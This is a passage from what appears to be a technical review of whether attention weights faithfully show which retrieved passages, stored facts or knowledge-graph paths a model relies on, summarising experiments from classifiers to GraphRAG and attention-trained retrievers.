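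In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on LSTM networks that sorted texts into two classes. In the first, they trained the network with all attention weights fixed to be equal. On two collections of news texts, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01. They dropped those collections because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

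Another test retrained the network from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. They varied little for single sentences from film reviews but a good deal for hospital records of patients without diabetes, so the large differences that Jain and Wallace found in those records are less striking.

The remaining tests used two more networks. One, called an "adversary", was an LSTM trained to match the original network's predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original's. The other was a simple network that processed each word separately and classified the texts using fixed attention weights from one of the LSTMs. The table gives the F1 scores.

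| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
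| Simple network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary, because they mark words that help a quite different network. The adversary's weights helped the simple network much less in all but the anaemia task.

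The weights of the adversaries in this table diverged from the original weights by an average of 0.58 to 0.65, close to the maximum. On film reviews, the adversary classified as well as the original, even though the simple network did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. An LSTM can evidently classify reviews well while attending to unhelpful words, presumably because those words' vectors also contain information from the rest of the review. On the diabetes task, the adversary did worse than an LSTM with equal weights, but it matched the original when Wiegreffe and Pinter asked for a smaller divergence of about 0.4.

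The simple-network test is good evidence that learned weights follow relevance. It is weaker evidence about what the LSTM used, because the adversary made the same predictions on film reviews without such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves write that their adversaries should make people hesitate if they want attention to give one true, faithful explanation.

### What counts as an explanation

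Much of this dispute depends on whether an explanation has to be unique. Jain and Wallace require that very different weights lead to different predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention offers an explanation without ruling out others, and that a merely plausible account doesn't have to be unique. Their reply is sound for someone who wants a plausible account of an answer, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know which passage the answer depended on. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that Jain and Wallace's requirement makes sense for that purpose.

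Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, state the stricter requirement as a counterfactual, that the prediction would have been different if the weights had been different. They also describe cases where this fails for harmless reasons. For example, a film review may praise the film in several places, and a high weight on any one of them would be enough for a favourable prediction. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and duplicate passages cause the same problem for deletion.

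Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone with this goal would use attention at all. In their reading of the dispute, the person who wants the explanation is usually a model developer, who needs to know which inputs mattered most and cares about faithfulness more than plausibility. Researchers had already designed input-saliency methods for that purpose. One of the simplest multiplies the gradient by the input itself:

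$$\text{saliency}_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector for input word $i$ and $f(x)$ is the model's score for its prediction. The gradient alone measures how sensitive the score is to a change in the word, while the product estimates how much the word added to the score. For example, if the score is $3x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 2$, it is three times as sensitive to the first input, but that input adds only 0.3 and the second adds 2.

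These methods have an advantage for retrieved knowledge because a gradient follows every route from the input to the answer, including those through the question's tokens. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, and Bastings and Filippova note that it needs only a line of code. They also cite translation, where saliency methods matched words to their translations better than attention did.

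Saliency also has problems. If a model is already nearly certain of "Canberra", a small change to any passage barely changes the output, so the gradients are all close to zero. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, but its result depends on the choice of empty input. Bastings and Filippova add that some saliency methods give unreliable results, and that scores for single words cannot describe how a network combines them. Their argument for saliency over attention is strong for a developer who can compute the model's gradients. It does not apply to other aims, such as highlighting text to help people work faster, for which they accept that attention may be useful.

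### When the output determines the weights

Part of P3 is algebraic. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked whether a head's output determines its attention weights when the value vectors are fixed. If it does, they call the weights identifiable.

Let $f_i$ be the transformed value of item $i$, and suppose that two sets of weights, $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$, give the same output. Their difference, $\delta = \alpha' - \alpha$, must then meet two conditions:

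$$\sum_i \delta_i f_i = 0 \qquad\quad \sum_i \delta_i = 0$$

The first condition keeps the output the same, and the second keeps the total weight at 1. If only $\delta = 0$ meets both, the value vectors are affinely independent and the output determines the weights. Three points are affinely independent if they do not lie on one line, and four if they do not lie in one plane. In $d$ dimensions, at most $d + 1$ points can be affinely independent, so with more items than that, some nonzero $\delta$ always meets both conditions. Softmax makes every weight positive, so adding any small enough multiple of $\delta$ leaves them all positive. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give exactly the same output.

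The three passages about Australia's capital originally had the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). These form a triangle, so the output (0.67, 0.24) can come only from the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose the retriever adds passage D, which mentions both cities and has the value (0.5, 0.5) and a score of 1. There are now four values in two dimensions.

| Weights | A | B | C | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
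| As the softmax computes them | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.20 | (0.63, 0.29) |
| D's weight moved to A and B | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.00 | (0.63, 0.29) |
| B's weight moved to D, with as much from A | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.59 | (0.63, 0.29) |

Nothing later in the model could distinguish these rows, but someone reading the last row would conclude that the model mainly used D. A softmax can get arbitrarily close to the zeros in the table.

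For $n$ items, the weights can change in at least $n - d - 1$ independent directions without changing the output. Here $d$ is the dimension of the value vectors inside one head, because the output matrix cannot add dimensions. In Llama 3 8B, $d$ is 128. Ten separately stored facts therefore usually have unique weights, since ten vectors in 128 dimensions are affinely independent unless they are related in some special way. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has at least 871 such directions in every head.

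Duplicate passages are the most important special case, because they allow different weights to give the same output even in a small set. If two facts have the same value, moving weight between them doesn't change the output. In the earlier example, two copies of passage A received 0.40 each, and weights of 0.79 and 0.01 would have given the same output. Two passages that state the same fact in different words will have similar but not identical values, so moving weight between them changes the output slightly.

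Even when there are many free directions, some weights can change very little. Weights can't be negative, so an item with a weight of 0.001 can lose no more than 0.001, and this may allow only a tiny move in a given direction. Brunner and colleagues measured how much of the real weights in BERT has no effect. They split each set of weights into a part that the values cancel completely and a remainder, which they call effective attention. For texts with fewer tokens than the 64 dimensions of BERT's heads, effective and ordinary attention were identical. The correlation between them fell as texts grew towards 128 tokens. The large weights that BERT's middle layers put on separator tokens mostly disappeared from effective attention, which fits the finding that separators have short value vectors.

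Effective attention can be negative, so it no longer divides a fixed total among the items. Naim and Asher propose a version that always adds up to 1, but their proof that it is never negative is mistaken. With three items whose values are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2, and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their method gives 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

Even unique weights do not make P3 true, because many different outputs can lead to the same answer. With the original three passages, the model answers "Canberra" whenever A's weight is larger than B's. It would therefore give that answer with weights of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85, which put most of the attention on the passage about rainfall. The algebra shows only whether other weights could have produced one head's output.

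### Whether a model could produce the other weights

Even if other weights would give the same answer, the model may be unable to compute them. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that Brunner and colleagues considered how a head uses its weights but not how it calculates them. The scores are dot products, so if the keys have 64 entries, the table of scores for all pairs of tokens has at most 64 linearly independent rows, however long the text is. Most possible tables of weights for a long text could not be produced from scores within this limit.

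Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a small transformer to classify film reviews. They then took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 alternative tables of weights for each, using Brunner and colleagues' method. Every alternative needed more than 64 independent rows, so the head could not have produced any of them.

The result makes the algebra less worrying, but Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights can still be non-unique. They constructed their alternative weights at random, so others that meet the limit may exist. They suggest giving each head longer value vectors. With 512 entries instead of 64, the weights stayed unique for reviews of up to about 380 tokens, and the models with short keys classified about as accurately as ordinary ones.

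Jain and Wallace had conceded that a network's own attention step might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights. The trained adversaries partly address this objection, because they computed very different weights themselves. But an adversary has different parameters from the original network, so its word vectors differ as well as its attention weights. It shows that a network of the same design can make the same predictions with different attention weights, but not whether the original network could.

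### From words in a review to retrieved passages

Nearly all of these experiments used a single attention step over the words of one text. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argue that such tasks are a poor test because the networks hardly need attention. When they shuffled the attention weights of trained networks, accuracy fell by an average of about 4 percentage points on four text-classification tasks, by 45 to 55 points on questions about CNN articles, and by 65 to 69 points on questions about short stories. The BLEU score of an English-to-German translation system dropped from 31.3 to 1.6.

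They explain the difference by what the weights depend on. When a network classifies a single text, each word's score depends only on that word's vector, so attention works like a gate that lets some words through more than others. In question answering, the scores also depend on the question. Retrieval is much more like question answering than like sorting reviews, so these results suggest P3 is closer to the truth for retrieved items than the early experiments implied.

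The size of the drop exaggerates this, however. In these question-answering networks, the final layer received only the weighted sum of the passage. The question could affect the answer only through the weights, so shuffling them was almost the same as discarding the question. A current language model has the question in its prompt as text and can combine it with the passages in many layers. On the same kinds of question, Jain and Wallace also found that the weights agreed poorly with measures of each word's influence based on gradients and deletion. A network can depend heavily on its weights as a whole even if their order is not a good guide to how much each word influences the answer.

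Wiegreffe and Pinter also noticed that when Jain and Wallace's search found other weights for a question, the examples shown put the attention on another occurrence of the correct word. The same problem with duplicates is likely to be common in retrieval.

Attention weights agreed best with other measures when each word's vector came from that word alone. This finding should carry over directly to retrieved knowledge, because it concerns what a vector contains. KBLaM's stored facts and the slots of a key-value memory network are also encoded separately. Passages in a prompt mix from the second layer on, so they are more like the words in a BiLSTM.

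The results about how often predictions stay the same are harder to transfer to language models. A classifier chooses among two to ten classes, and many changes to its input don't change its choice. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, so almost any change may alter the wording. Serrano and Smith warn that changes in the top choice would be too crude a measure for such models. However, changing the weights of one of a transformer's many heads may not affect the answer, because other heads bring in the same passage.

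P3 is therefore most plausible when a system attends to a few separately encoded facts and only one of them contains the answer. It is least plausible when a single head attends to a long prompt in which several passages agree.

### Training weights to match human reasons

The trained adversaries show that attention weights depend partly on what a network's training rewards. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) found that training can also produce weights that mislead people about what a model uses. Other researchers have trained attention to fall on the words that people consider the evidence.

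Vargas, Valem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Topical Similarity*, did this with a retriever. They started from Contriever, a network that turns questions and passages into vectors, and trained it on reports of clinical trials. For each question, such as whether a programme called Tar Wars improved knowledge about tobacco, experts had marked the words in the report that gave the result. The training minimised the sum of two terms:

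$$L = L_{\text{retrieval}} + \lambda\, \text{KL}(r \,\|\, a)$$

The first term is small when the retriever scores passages with marked evidence above other passages from the same report. The second term compares $r$ with $a$. The shares in $r$ sum to 1 over the marked words and are larger for nouns and verbs than for words like "the". $a$ is the retriever's last-layer attention, averaged over the heads. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if $r$ and $a$ match, and $\lambda$ sets how much the match counts.

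| Retriever | Recall at 1 | Mean reciprocal rank | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever without this training | 0.021 | 0.106 | 0.427 | 0.173 |
| λ = 0 | 0.202 | 0.430 | 0.207 | 0.106 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.190 | 0.417 | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| λ = 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.393 | 0.094 | 0.111 |

Recall at 1 is the share of the evidence passages that the retriever ranks first. It was 13 per cent lower in the λ = 0.05 version than in the λ = 0 version, so better-aligned attention came with worse retrieval. Vargas and colleagues consider this loss minor, and all three trained versions were far better than the original Contriever. The study covered only one dataset and two nonzero values of λ, so the size of the trade-off may differ with other datasets or values.

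The last two columns measure faithfulness. Sufficiency is how much a passage's score falls when the retriever is given only the words that the explanation highlights. Comprehensiveness is how much the score falls when those words are removed. Alignment cut the sufficiency figure by more than half, so the highlighted words became a much better substitute for the whole passage. The comprehensiveness figure hardly changed and stayed below the untrained Contriever's. The retriever could still score a passage almost as highly without the highlighted words, so their large weights did not show that it needed them.

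## Tests on stored facts and knowledge graphs

Stored facts are easier to experiment on than the words of a film review. Each item is a separate statement, so researchers can remove it, falsify it or swap it for another, and see how the answers change. These experiments mainly test P1, the premise that items affect the answer only through the weighted sum. They also give some evidence on P4, the premise that an item gets weight because of its content. The most detailed experiments date from 2019 to 2021, around the time of the dispute over text classifiers, and use networks much smaller than today's language models.

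### Planted facts in a memory network

Sydorova, Poerner and Roth (2019), in *Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text*, mixed fake facts into the memory of a question-answering network and checked which explanation methods wrongly pointed to them. The network, TextKBQA, is a key-value memory network that other researchers introduced in 2017. It fills blanks in sentences such as "Chicago is the third most populous city in ___". Its memory holds 8 million facts from the knowledge graph Freebase and 300,000 sentences from the web. For each question, it considers only the items that share an entity with the question, which can still number in the thousands.

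TextKBQA searches its memory in three hops. As in Miller and colleagues' film network, an item the network reads at one hop also changes the query for the next. The item's attention weight does not measure this effect.

Sydorova and colleagues compared attention weights from the first hop, the last hop and the average over all three hops with two methods that rerun the network. The first, deletion, removes an item and scores it by the fall in the answer's logit, as a proportion of the logit's original value. The second, LIME, is a general method for explaining models. It runs the network on 1,000 random selections of about half the items, then fits a linear formula that predicts the logit from which items were present. Each item's coefficient is its score.

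To make the fake facts, the researchers took facts from a different question and replaced their subjects with entities from the original question. One question asked who played Patrick Bateman, a Wall Street serial killer, and its fake facts included "This year Herod divided Wall Street into four kingdoms". If the network could answer correctly from the fake facts alone, the researchers discarded them and drew another set. They then gave the network the real and fake facts together. It answered 2,661 of 9,309 questions correctly. On those 2,661, a method scored a hit if the fact it ranked highest was real.

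| Method | Hits out of 2,661 | Accuracy | Accuracy rescaled so that chance is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2,570 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| LIME | 2,271 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Attention, last hop | 2,116 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Attention, average of three hops | 2,081 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Attention, first hop | 1,849 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Random item | 1,458 | 0.55 | 0 |

The weights were clearly better than chance, but even at the last hop the item with the most weight was fake for one question in five. The first hop's low score would be expected if much of an item's effect runs through later queries, which would make P1 false for those weights. Sydorova and colleagues suspect that the last hop matters most for choosing the answer. The gap between the last hop and deletion could come from side routes or from differences between the value vectors, and the test cannot separate the two.

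The test relies on the assumption that a real fact is responsible if the network fails with the fake facts alone and succeeds with both sets. This is usually reasonable, but a real fact might restore the right answer merely by taking weight away from a misleading fake one. Any real fact also counts as a hit, even one irrelevant to the answer, so deletion may have found the decisive fact less than 97 per cent of the time. The test also somewhat favours deletion and LIME, because it identifies the important facts by what happens when the network lacks them. That is a fair standard for influence, but using it to judge explanations assumes that they should show influence.

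Sydorova and colleagues also asked 25 computer science students, researchers and IT professionals to judge the explanations. They used two versions of TextKBQA, one with an F1 score of 40 out of 100 and a less thoroughly trained one with a score of 23. In each task, participants saw an answer that both versions had given and two lists, one per version, of the five items that an explanation method ranked highest. They chose the list that explained the answer better. The researchers converted the choices into a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference and higher scores mean participants favoured the stronger version's lists. Deletion scored 0.524, LIME 0.476 and averaged attention 0.386. With attention, participants preferred the weaker version's list in 49.5 per cent of tasks and the stronger version's in 19.5 per cent.

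The methods ranked in the same order as in the fake-facts test. Sydorova and colleagues take this as support for that test, but the support is weak. Deletion produced identical lists for the two versions in 120 of its 200 tasks, so participants often had no basis for choosing, which largely explains why its score is close to 0.5. The study also measured plausibility, so a faithful account of the weaker version's attention would have scored badly if that version really did attend to sensible-looking facts.

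### When the right path gets little weight

Paul and Frank (2019), in *Ranking and Selecting Multi-Hop Knowledge Paths to Better Predict Human Needs*, used attention over whole graph paths. Their network reads a sentence from a story and predicts which needs, such as rest or status, lie behind a character's feelings. The system searches ConceptNet for paths that connect words in the story to the names of the needs. It ranks them by how central their concepts are in that part of the graph, and keeps the top three for each need. The network then gives each path a weight:

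$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sigma(s_i)}{\sum_j \sigma(s_j)} \qquad\quad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

This formula gives flatter weights than softmax when the scores are positive. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.42, 0.35 and 0.24, while softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A weight of 0.42 in this system can therefore reflect as strong a match as a weight of 0.67 in a system that uses softmax.

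In one story, a man drives home "after an exhausting day" of queuing to renew his driving licence. Without ConceptNet, the network predicted status, approval and order. With it, the network gave a high weight to a path from "exhausting" through "fatigue" to "rest", and correctly predicted rest. Paul and Frank also show a failure in which the search found a relevant path but the network attended to other paths.

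A comparison of ways to choose the paths suggests that such failures were not isolated. The network's F1 score was 37.7 without any paths, 39.2 with paths selected by the graph ranking, and 36.9 with every path the search had found, which was worse than using none. If attention had reliably weighted paths by their content, it should have given the bad ones little weight. The length of the full list may also have lowered the score, since the weights have to spread over more items.

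Even the selected paths were often poor. Three experts reviewed paths for 50 sentences and judged that the system had found a relevant path in 34 per cent of cases and a partly relevant one in another 24 per cent. In the remaining 42 per cent, no set of weights over those paths could have highlighted good evidence.

### Changing every fact in the graph

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, asked whether networks that use a knowledge graph depend on what its facts say. They trained two networks with ConceptNet, stopped the training, altered the whole graph and measured accuracy again. One was a relation network, which uses attention to combine the paths between concepts in a question and concepts in a possible answer. The other, MHGRN, is a graph network that passes information along paths of several links and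 also weights them. Both score an answer $y$ to a question $x$ from two vectors:

$$S(x, y) = f\big([h_{\text{text}};\ h_{\text{graph}}]\big)$$

Here $h_{\text{text}}$ comes from running BERT on the question and answer, $h_{\text{graph}}$ summarises the paths, and $f$ is a small classifier. The output of $f$ need not depend on $h_{\text{graph}}$.

Raman and colleagues altered the graph in five ways. They swapped relations between random pairs of facts, replaced each relation with the one a separate model scored as least plausible, rewired facts to new objects, and deleted all but ten of the graph's facts. The fifth method used reinforcement learning to find implausible relations that would keep accuracy high. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over three runs, on CommonsenseQA, which has five answer options per question, and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions with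 four options each.

| Graph | CommonsenseQA, relation network | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, relation network | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (trained without a graph) | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Original | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped | 53.4 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Relations replaced | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Facts rewired | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
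| All but ten facts deleted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Relations replaced by learning | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Original, but graph vector set to zero | 53.1 | 54.0 | 64.8 | 66.4 |

On CommonsenseQA, replacing the relations removed the whole benefit of the graph, so the networks did depend on the graph's content. But the same change did not reduce the relation network's performance on OpenBookQA. One possible reason for the difference is that CommonsenseQA's questions were built from ConceptNet, so ConceptNet's facts are closely tied to the right answers.

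The last row shows another problem with crediting the graph for the gain on OpenBookQA. With the graph's vector set to zero, the relation network still scored 2.8 points higher than a network trained without a graph, over half of the total gain of 4.8. The graph may have helped during training by changing how the network processes text. If so, the facts would affect the answers in a way that no attention weight measures. The difference could also be due to chance, since accuracy on this dataset varies a good deal between training runs.

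Learned replacement kept about half of the graph's benefit on CommonsenseQA, although the scoring model rated the altered facts as far less plausible. Because the method searched for changes that would preserve accuracy, this result shows only that the network performs fairly well with some nonsensical graphs. The simple replacements show that it does not do so with most. Raman and colleagues also found that ConceptNet contains wrong relations, which their changes sometimes corrected.

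The experiment tests whether the networks depend on the graph's meaning. It does not test attention weights directly, because it never compares a path's weight with its influence. If a network does equally well when the facts are false, the content of its top-weighted facts cannot explain its success. This conclusion applies to overall accuracy and not to each answer, since an altered graph might correct some answers and make as many others wrong.

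The researchers found a similar pattern in two systems that recommend music and films. Replacing the relations lowered the systems' scores by at most 0.12 points out of 100, while deleting nearly all the facts removed the benefit of the graph. One of the systems, KGCN, did almost as well when each item had random neighbours in the graph, scoring 55.9 instead of 56.0 on the music data.

For the question-answering networks, Raman and colleagues also had three people rate the paths with the most attention. They took questions that MHGRN had answered correctly and found the top path for each answer option. The raters judged whether each path made sense and whether it was relevant to the question and that answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the original graph averaged 0.36 for making sense on both datasets, but only 0.08 for relevance on CommonsenseQA and 0.11 on OpenBookQA. With the learned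 alterations, the relevance scores were 0.12 and 0.10.

These ratings are low even for the original graph, so the paths were not plausible explanations. This may be partly because most of the paths led to wrong answers, for which a relevant path may not exist. The raters also agreed only slightly with one another. As with the human study of TextKBQA, the ratings don't show whether the weights were faithful.

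### Counting links instead of reading them

These networks seem to depend little on what the graph means. In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that they mostly use the number and type of its links. They retrained three graph networks, including MHGRN, with a penalty that removes unneeded parameters, and accuracy did not fall. The networks could discard the vectors that represent each concept's meaning, but they kept much of the part that encodes the types of links and concepts.

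One of the networks, QA-GNN, ends with an attention step that combines the vectors of all the concepts. The penalty removed the keys and queries from this step, which makes all the attention weights equal. The pruned network shows that a network of this design can answer equally well with equal weights. It doesn't prove that the original didn't use its own weights, because the pruned network, like the trained adversaries, has different parameters from the original.

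Wang and colleagues then built a much simpler replacement, in which each link has a single number between 0 and 1 that depends only on its relation and on the types of concept it connects. The concept types include whether a concept comes from the question or from the answer, but not what it is. Each concept adds up the numbers on its incoming links:

$$n_t = \sum_{s \to t} \big(e_{st} + n_s\big)$$

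Here $e_{st}$ is the number on the link from concept $s$ to concept $t$, and $n_s$ is the total at $s$ after the previous round. All totals start at zero. After two rounds, the graph's score is the total at a node that represents the whole question and answer. The system adds this score to one from the text.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | Trained parameters for the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
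| Text only | 68.7 | 64.8 | None |
| MHGRN | 71.1 | 66.9 | 547,000 |
| QA-GNN | 73.4 | 67.8 | 2,845,000 |
| Counter with learned numbers | 74.5 | 70.3 | 3,000 |

The counter beat both graph networks. An even simpler version, which counted how often each type of link occurred and passed the totals to a small network, reached 74.1 per cent on CommonsenseQA. The figures for OpenBookQA are less certain, because the text-only model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs.

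Attention weights are poorly suited to showing that a model counts the facts supporting each answer. Suppose three facts link the question to one answer and one fact links it to another, and all four have the same value vector. A model that scores answers by counting facts gives the first answer three times the score of the second. An attention step gives both answers the same output, because the weights sum to 1 whether there are three facts or one. A network that also counts links must do so in some other way, which the weights do not measure.

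Counting explains some of Raman and colleagues' results. Replacing the relations changes the types of links but not how many there are, so it could lower performance on one dataset and barely change it on another. Counting does not explain why OpenBookQA accuracy held up after all but ten facts were deleted, which left almost nothing to count. On that dataset, their networks may have used the graph very little.

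### Graph retrieval with language models

Many newer systems retrieve part of a knowledge graph and write its facts into a language model's prompt, a method called GraphRAG. *Empowering GraphRAG with Knowledge Filtering and Integration* (2025) gives some support to P4. It compared a language model's attention weights on retrieved paths, taken from one layer just above the middle, with labels marking which paths held the correct information, and the two agreed. The paper proposes discarding paths with low weights, on the grounds that they contribute little to the output. Discarding them also requires P1 and P2, because a path with a low weight in this layer may have influenced the answer elsewhere in the model or have a long value vector.

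*The Structural Attention Tax* (2026) found evidence against P4. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, facts written in graph format received two to three times as much attention per token as neutral text. Irrelevant facts drew almost the same attention as relevant ones, so the format seems to have mattered more than the content. The studies may disagree because they examined different layers and heads. Either way, it is risky to compare a graph fact's weight with that of an ordinary sentence in the same prompt.

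Attention to the right facts also poorly predicts whether the answer will be right. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B questions about films, with 20 facts per question. They measured the attention from the answer's tokens to the facts directly linking the question to the correct answer, subtracted the attention to everything else, and averaged the difference over all layers and heads. This score predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.55 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance.

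In the Llama answers, whether more attention to the linking facts went with more or fewer errors depended on how closely the model's internal vectors for the answer resembled the retrieved facts. When the resemblance was weak, 22.2 per cent of answers were wrong with low attention and 10.9 per cent with high attention. When it was strong, the error rates were 5.0 per cent with low attention and 9.5 per cent with high attention. Averaging all the heads may have hidden a few informative ones, but a high average weight on the right fact did not show that the model had used it correctly.

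Some systems supply graph paths as vectors that the model attends to directly. *S-Path-RAG* (2026) reports that these paths received 38.7 per cent of the attention in one such system, and that setting them to zero lowered F1 by 21.4 per cent. The drop is good evidence that the model used the paths as a group. The attention weights also correlated at 0.82 with the scores the system had already given the paths. This shows that higher-scoring paths tended to get more attention, but not that the path with the most weight had the most influence.

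Other systems compress the graph into one or more "graph tokens", vectors that the model processes along with the text. *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (2025) tested three such systems on questions that require the structure of a graph. Two did little or no better than versions without the graph's structure, and the third did worse. *When Graph Tokens Sink* (2026) removed, moved and swapped tokens, and found that the graph tokens with the most prominent internal activity were not the most important for the answer. Those tokens did not always get the most attention either.

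*On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (2026) points out that replacing a graph token with an average one shows only that the model depends on something specific to that input. Swapping in a token from a different graph, with the rest of the input unchanged, tests whether the model depends on the graph itself. On two datasets, Llama 2 showed this dependence when the written version of the graph was removed from the prompt. On another dataset, the tests found no clear effect of the token on Qwen2.5 3B, although the researchers could decode information about the graph from the token, so a vector can contain knowledge that the model doesn't use.

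Researchers can also explain GraphRAG answers by deleting parts of the graph instead of reading attention weights. *XGRAG* (Li, Bladinieres and colleagues, 2026) removes one entity or link at a time and measures how much the meaning of the answer changes. It first merges entities with different names for the same thing, such as "Dr. Watson" and "Watson", so that a deletion is less likely to leave a duplicate in the graph. But it evaluates explanations by whether the top-ranked parts of the graph resemble the answer. A method can therefore score well by finding facts on the same subject as the answer, even if the model did not depend on them.

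Recent models depend heavily on the content of graph facts when a question calls for specific knowledge. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 125 questions with 50 facts each. On average, 23 of the 50 were in the chain of facts leading to the answer. In tests with four of the models, replacing all the other facts with unrelated ones changed the F1 score by only 0.003. When Canedo replaced the chain as well, the six models' score fell from 0.627 to 0.231, even though the prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge. On questions they could not answer without a graph, the score fell to 0.006.

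This dependence is much stronger than the one Raman and colleagues found on OpenBookQA, where a network could often choose the right option from the text alone. Canedo's experiment shows that about half of the 50 retrieved facts could change with almost no effect on accuracy, even though attention would have divided its weight among all of them. Canedo did not measure attention, so the experiment does not show whether the models gave the chain more weight than the unrelated facts.

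## Attention over passages as a measure of relevance

The tests on graph facts gave mixed evidence on P4, the premise that an item gets weight because of its content. P4 is more doubtful for passages, because a passage's position in the prompt, length or punctuation might also attract weight. Even so, researchers have used attention to rank passages since 2020, often with good results, and these results are the best evidence for P4. However, they only measure relevance, and the argument that weights show what a model uses also requires evidence that the passages influence its output.

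### Training a retriever from attention

Training a retriever usually takes pairs of questions and relevant passages, which are expensive to label by hand. Counting any passage that contains the answer as relevant avoids the hand labeling, but it can include passages that don't answer the question. Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*, give the example of a sentence saying that Ada Lovelace died in London, which would count as relevant to the question of where she was born because she was also born there. They instead took their labels from the attention of the reader, the model that answers the questions.

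Their reader was Fusion-in-Decoder, which encodes each passage separately before a decoder attends to all of them. For each passage $p$, they averaged the decoder's attention scores over the passage's tokens, all $L$ layers and all $H$ heads, using only the scores computed for the first token of the answer:

$$G_p = \frac{1}{|p|\,L\,H}\sum_{j \in p}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} s_j^{(\ell,h)}$$

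These are the raw scores, before the softmax. A raw score equals the logarithm of the attention weight plus a constant shared by every token in that head, so ranking passages by $G_p$ is the same as ranking them by the average logarithm of their weights. A passage ranks high if many of its tokens get moderate weight, and a single token with a very large weight raises its rank little.

The retriever then learns to reproduce this ranking. A softmax over the passages turns the reader's scores into shares $\tilde{G}_p$ and the retriever's own scores into shares $\tilde{S}_p$, and training minimises the KL divergence between them:

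$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_p \tilde{G}_p\,\big(\log \tilde{G}_p - \log \tilde{S}_p\big)$$

After training, the new retriever fetches new passages, a new reader trains on those, and the process repeats.

Izacard and Grave first tested whether the attention scores could identify relevant passages. With 100 passages from DPR, a retriever trained on labelled pairs, the reader answered 48.2 per cent of Natural Questions correctly. With only DPR's top ten it answered 42.9 per cent, and with the ten that had the highest attention scores it answered 46.8 per cent. The attention scores had one advantage, since the reader had processed all 100 passages together with the question, while DPR compares the question with one vector per passage. The result applies to the ten passages as a set, so it doesn't show which of them the reader needed, and several may have contained the same answer.

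Training on these scores improved both retrieval and answer accuracy. When training started from passages that a word-matching method had fetched, two rounds raised the share of questions with an answer in the top 20 passages from 59.3 to 80.4 per cent. When it started from BERT, which had not been trained as a retriever, three rounds raised that share from 4.8 to 67.8 per cent. With DPR's passages as the starting point and a larger reader, test accuracy rose from 51.4 to 54.4 per cent on Natural Questions and from 67.6 to 72.5 per cent on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions.

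A retriever could hardly improve this much by copying scores unrelated to content, so this is strong evidence for P4 in Fusion-in-Decoder. Passage order cannot explain the result either, because it does not affect Fusion-in-Decoder's predictions.

*Scaling Down, LiTting Up* (2023) used the same kind of score to re-rank passages, without training a retriever on it. *Unveiling the Magic* (2024) applied the training method to decoder-only language models, where the scores have to come from self-attention over a single prompt. In these models, attention was not always a good training signal.

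### Re-ranking the passages in a prompt

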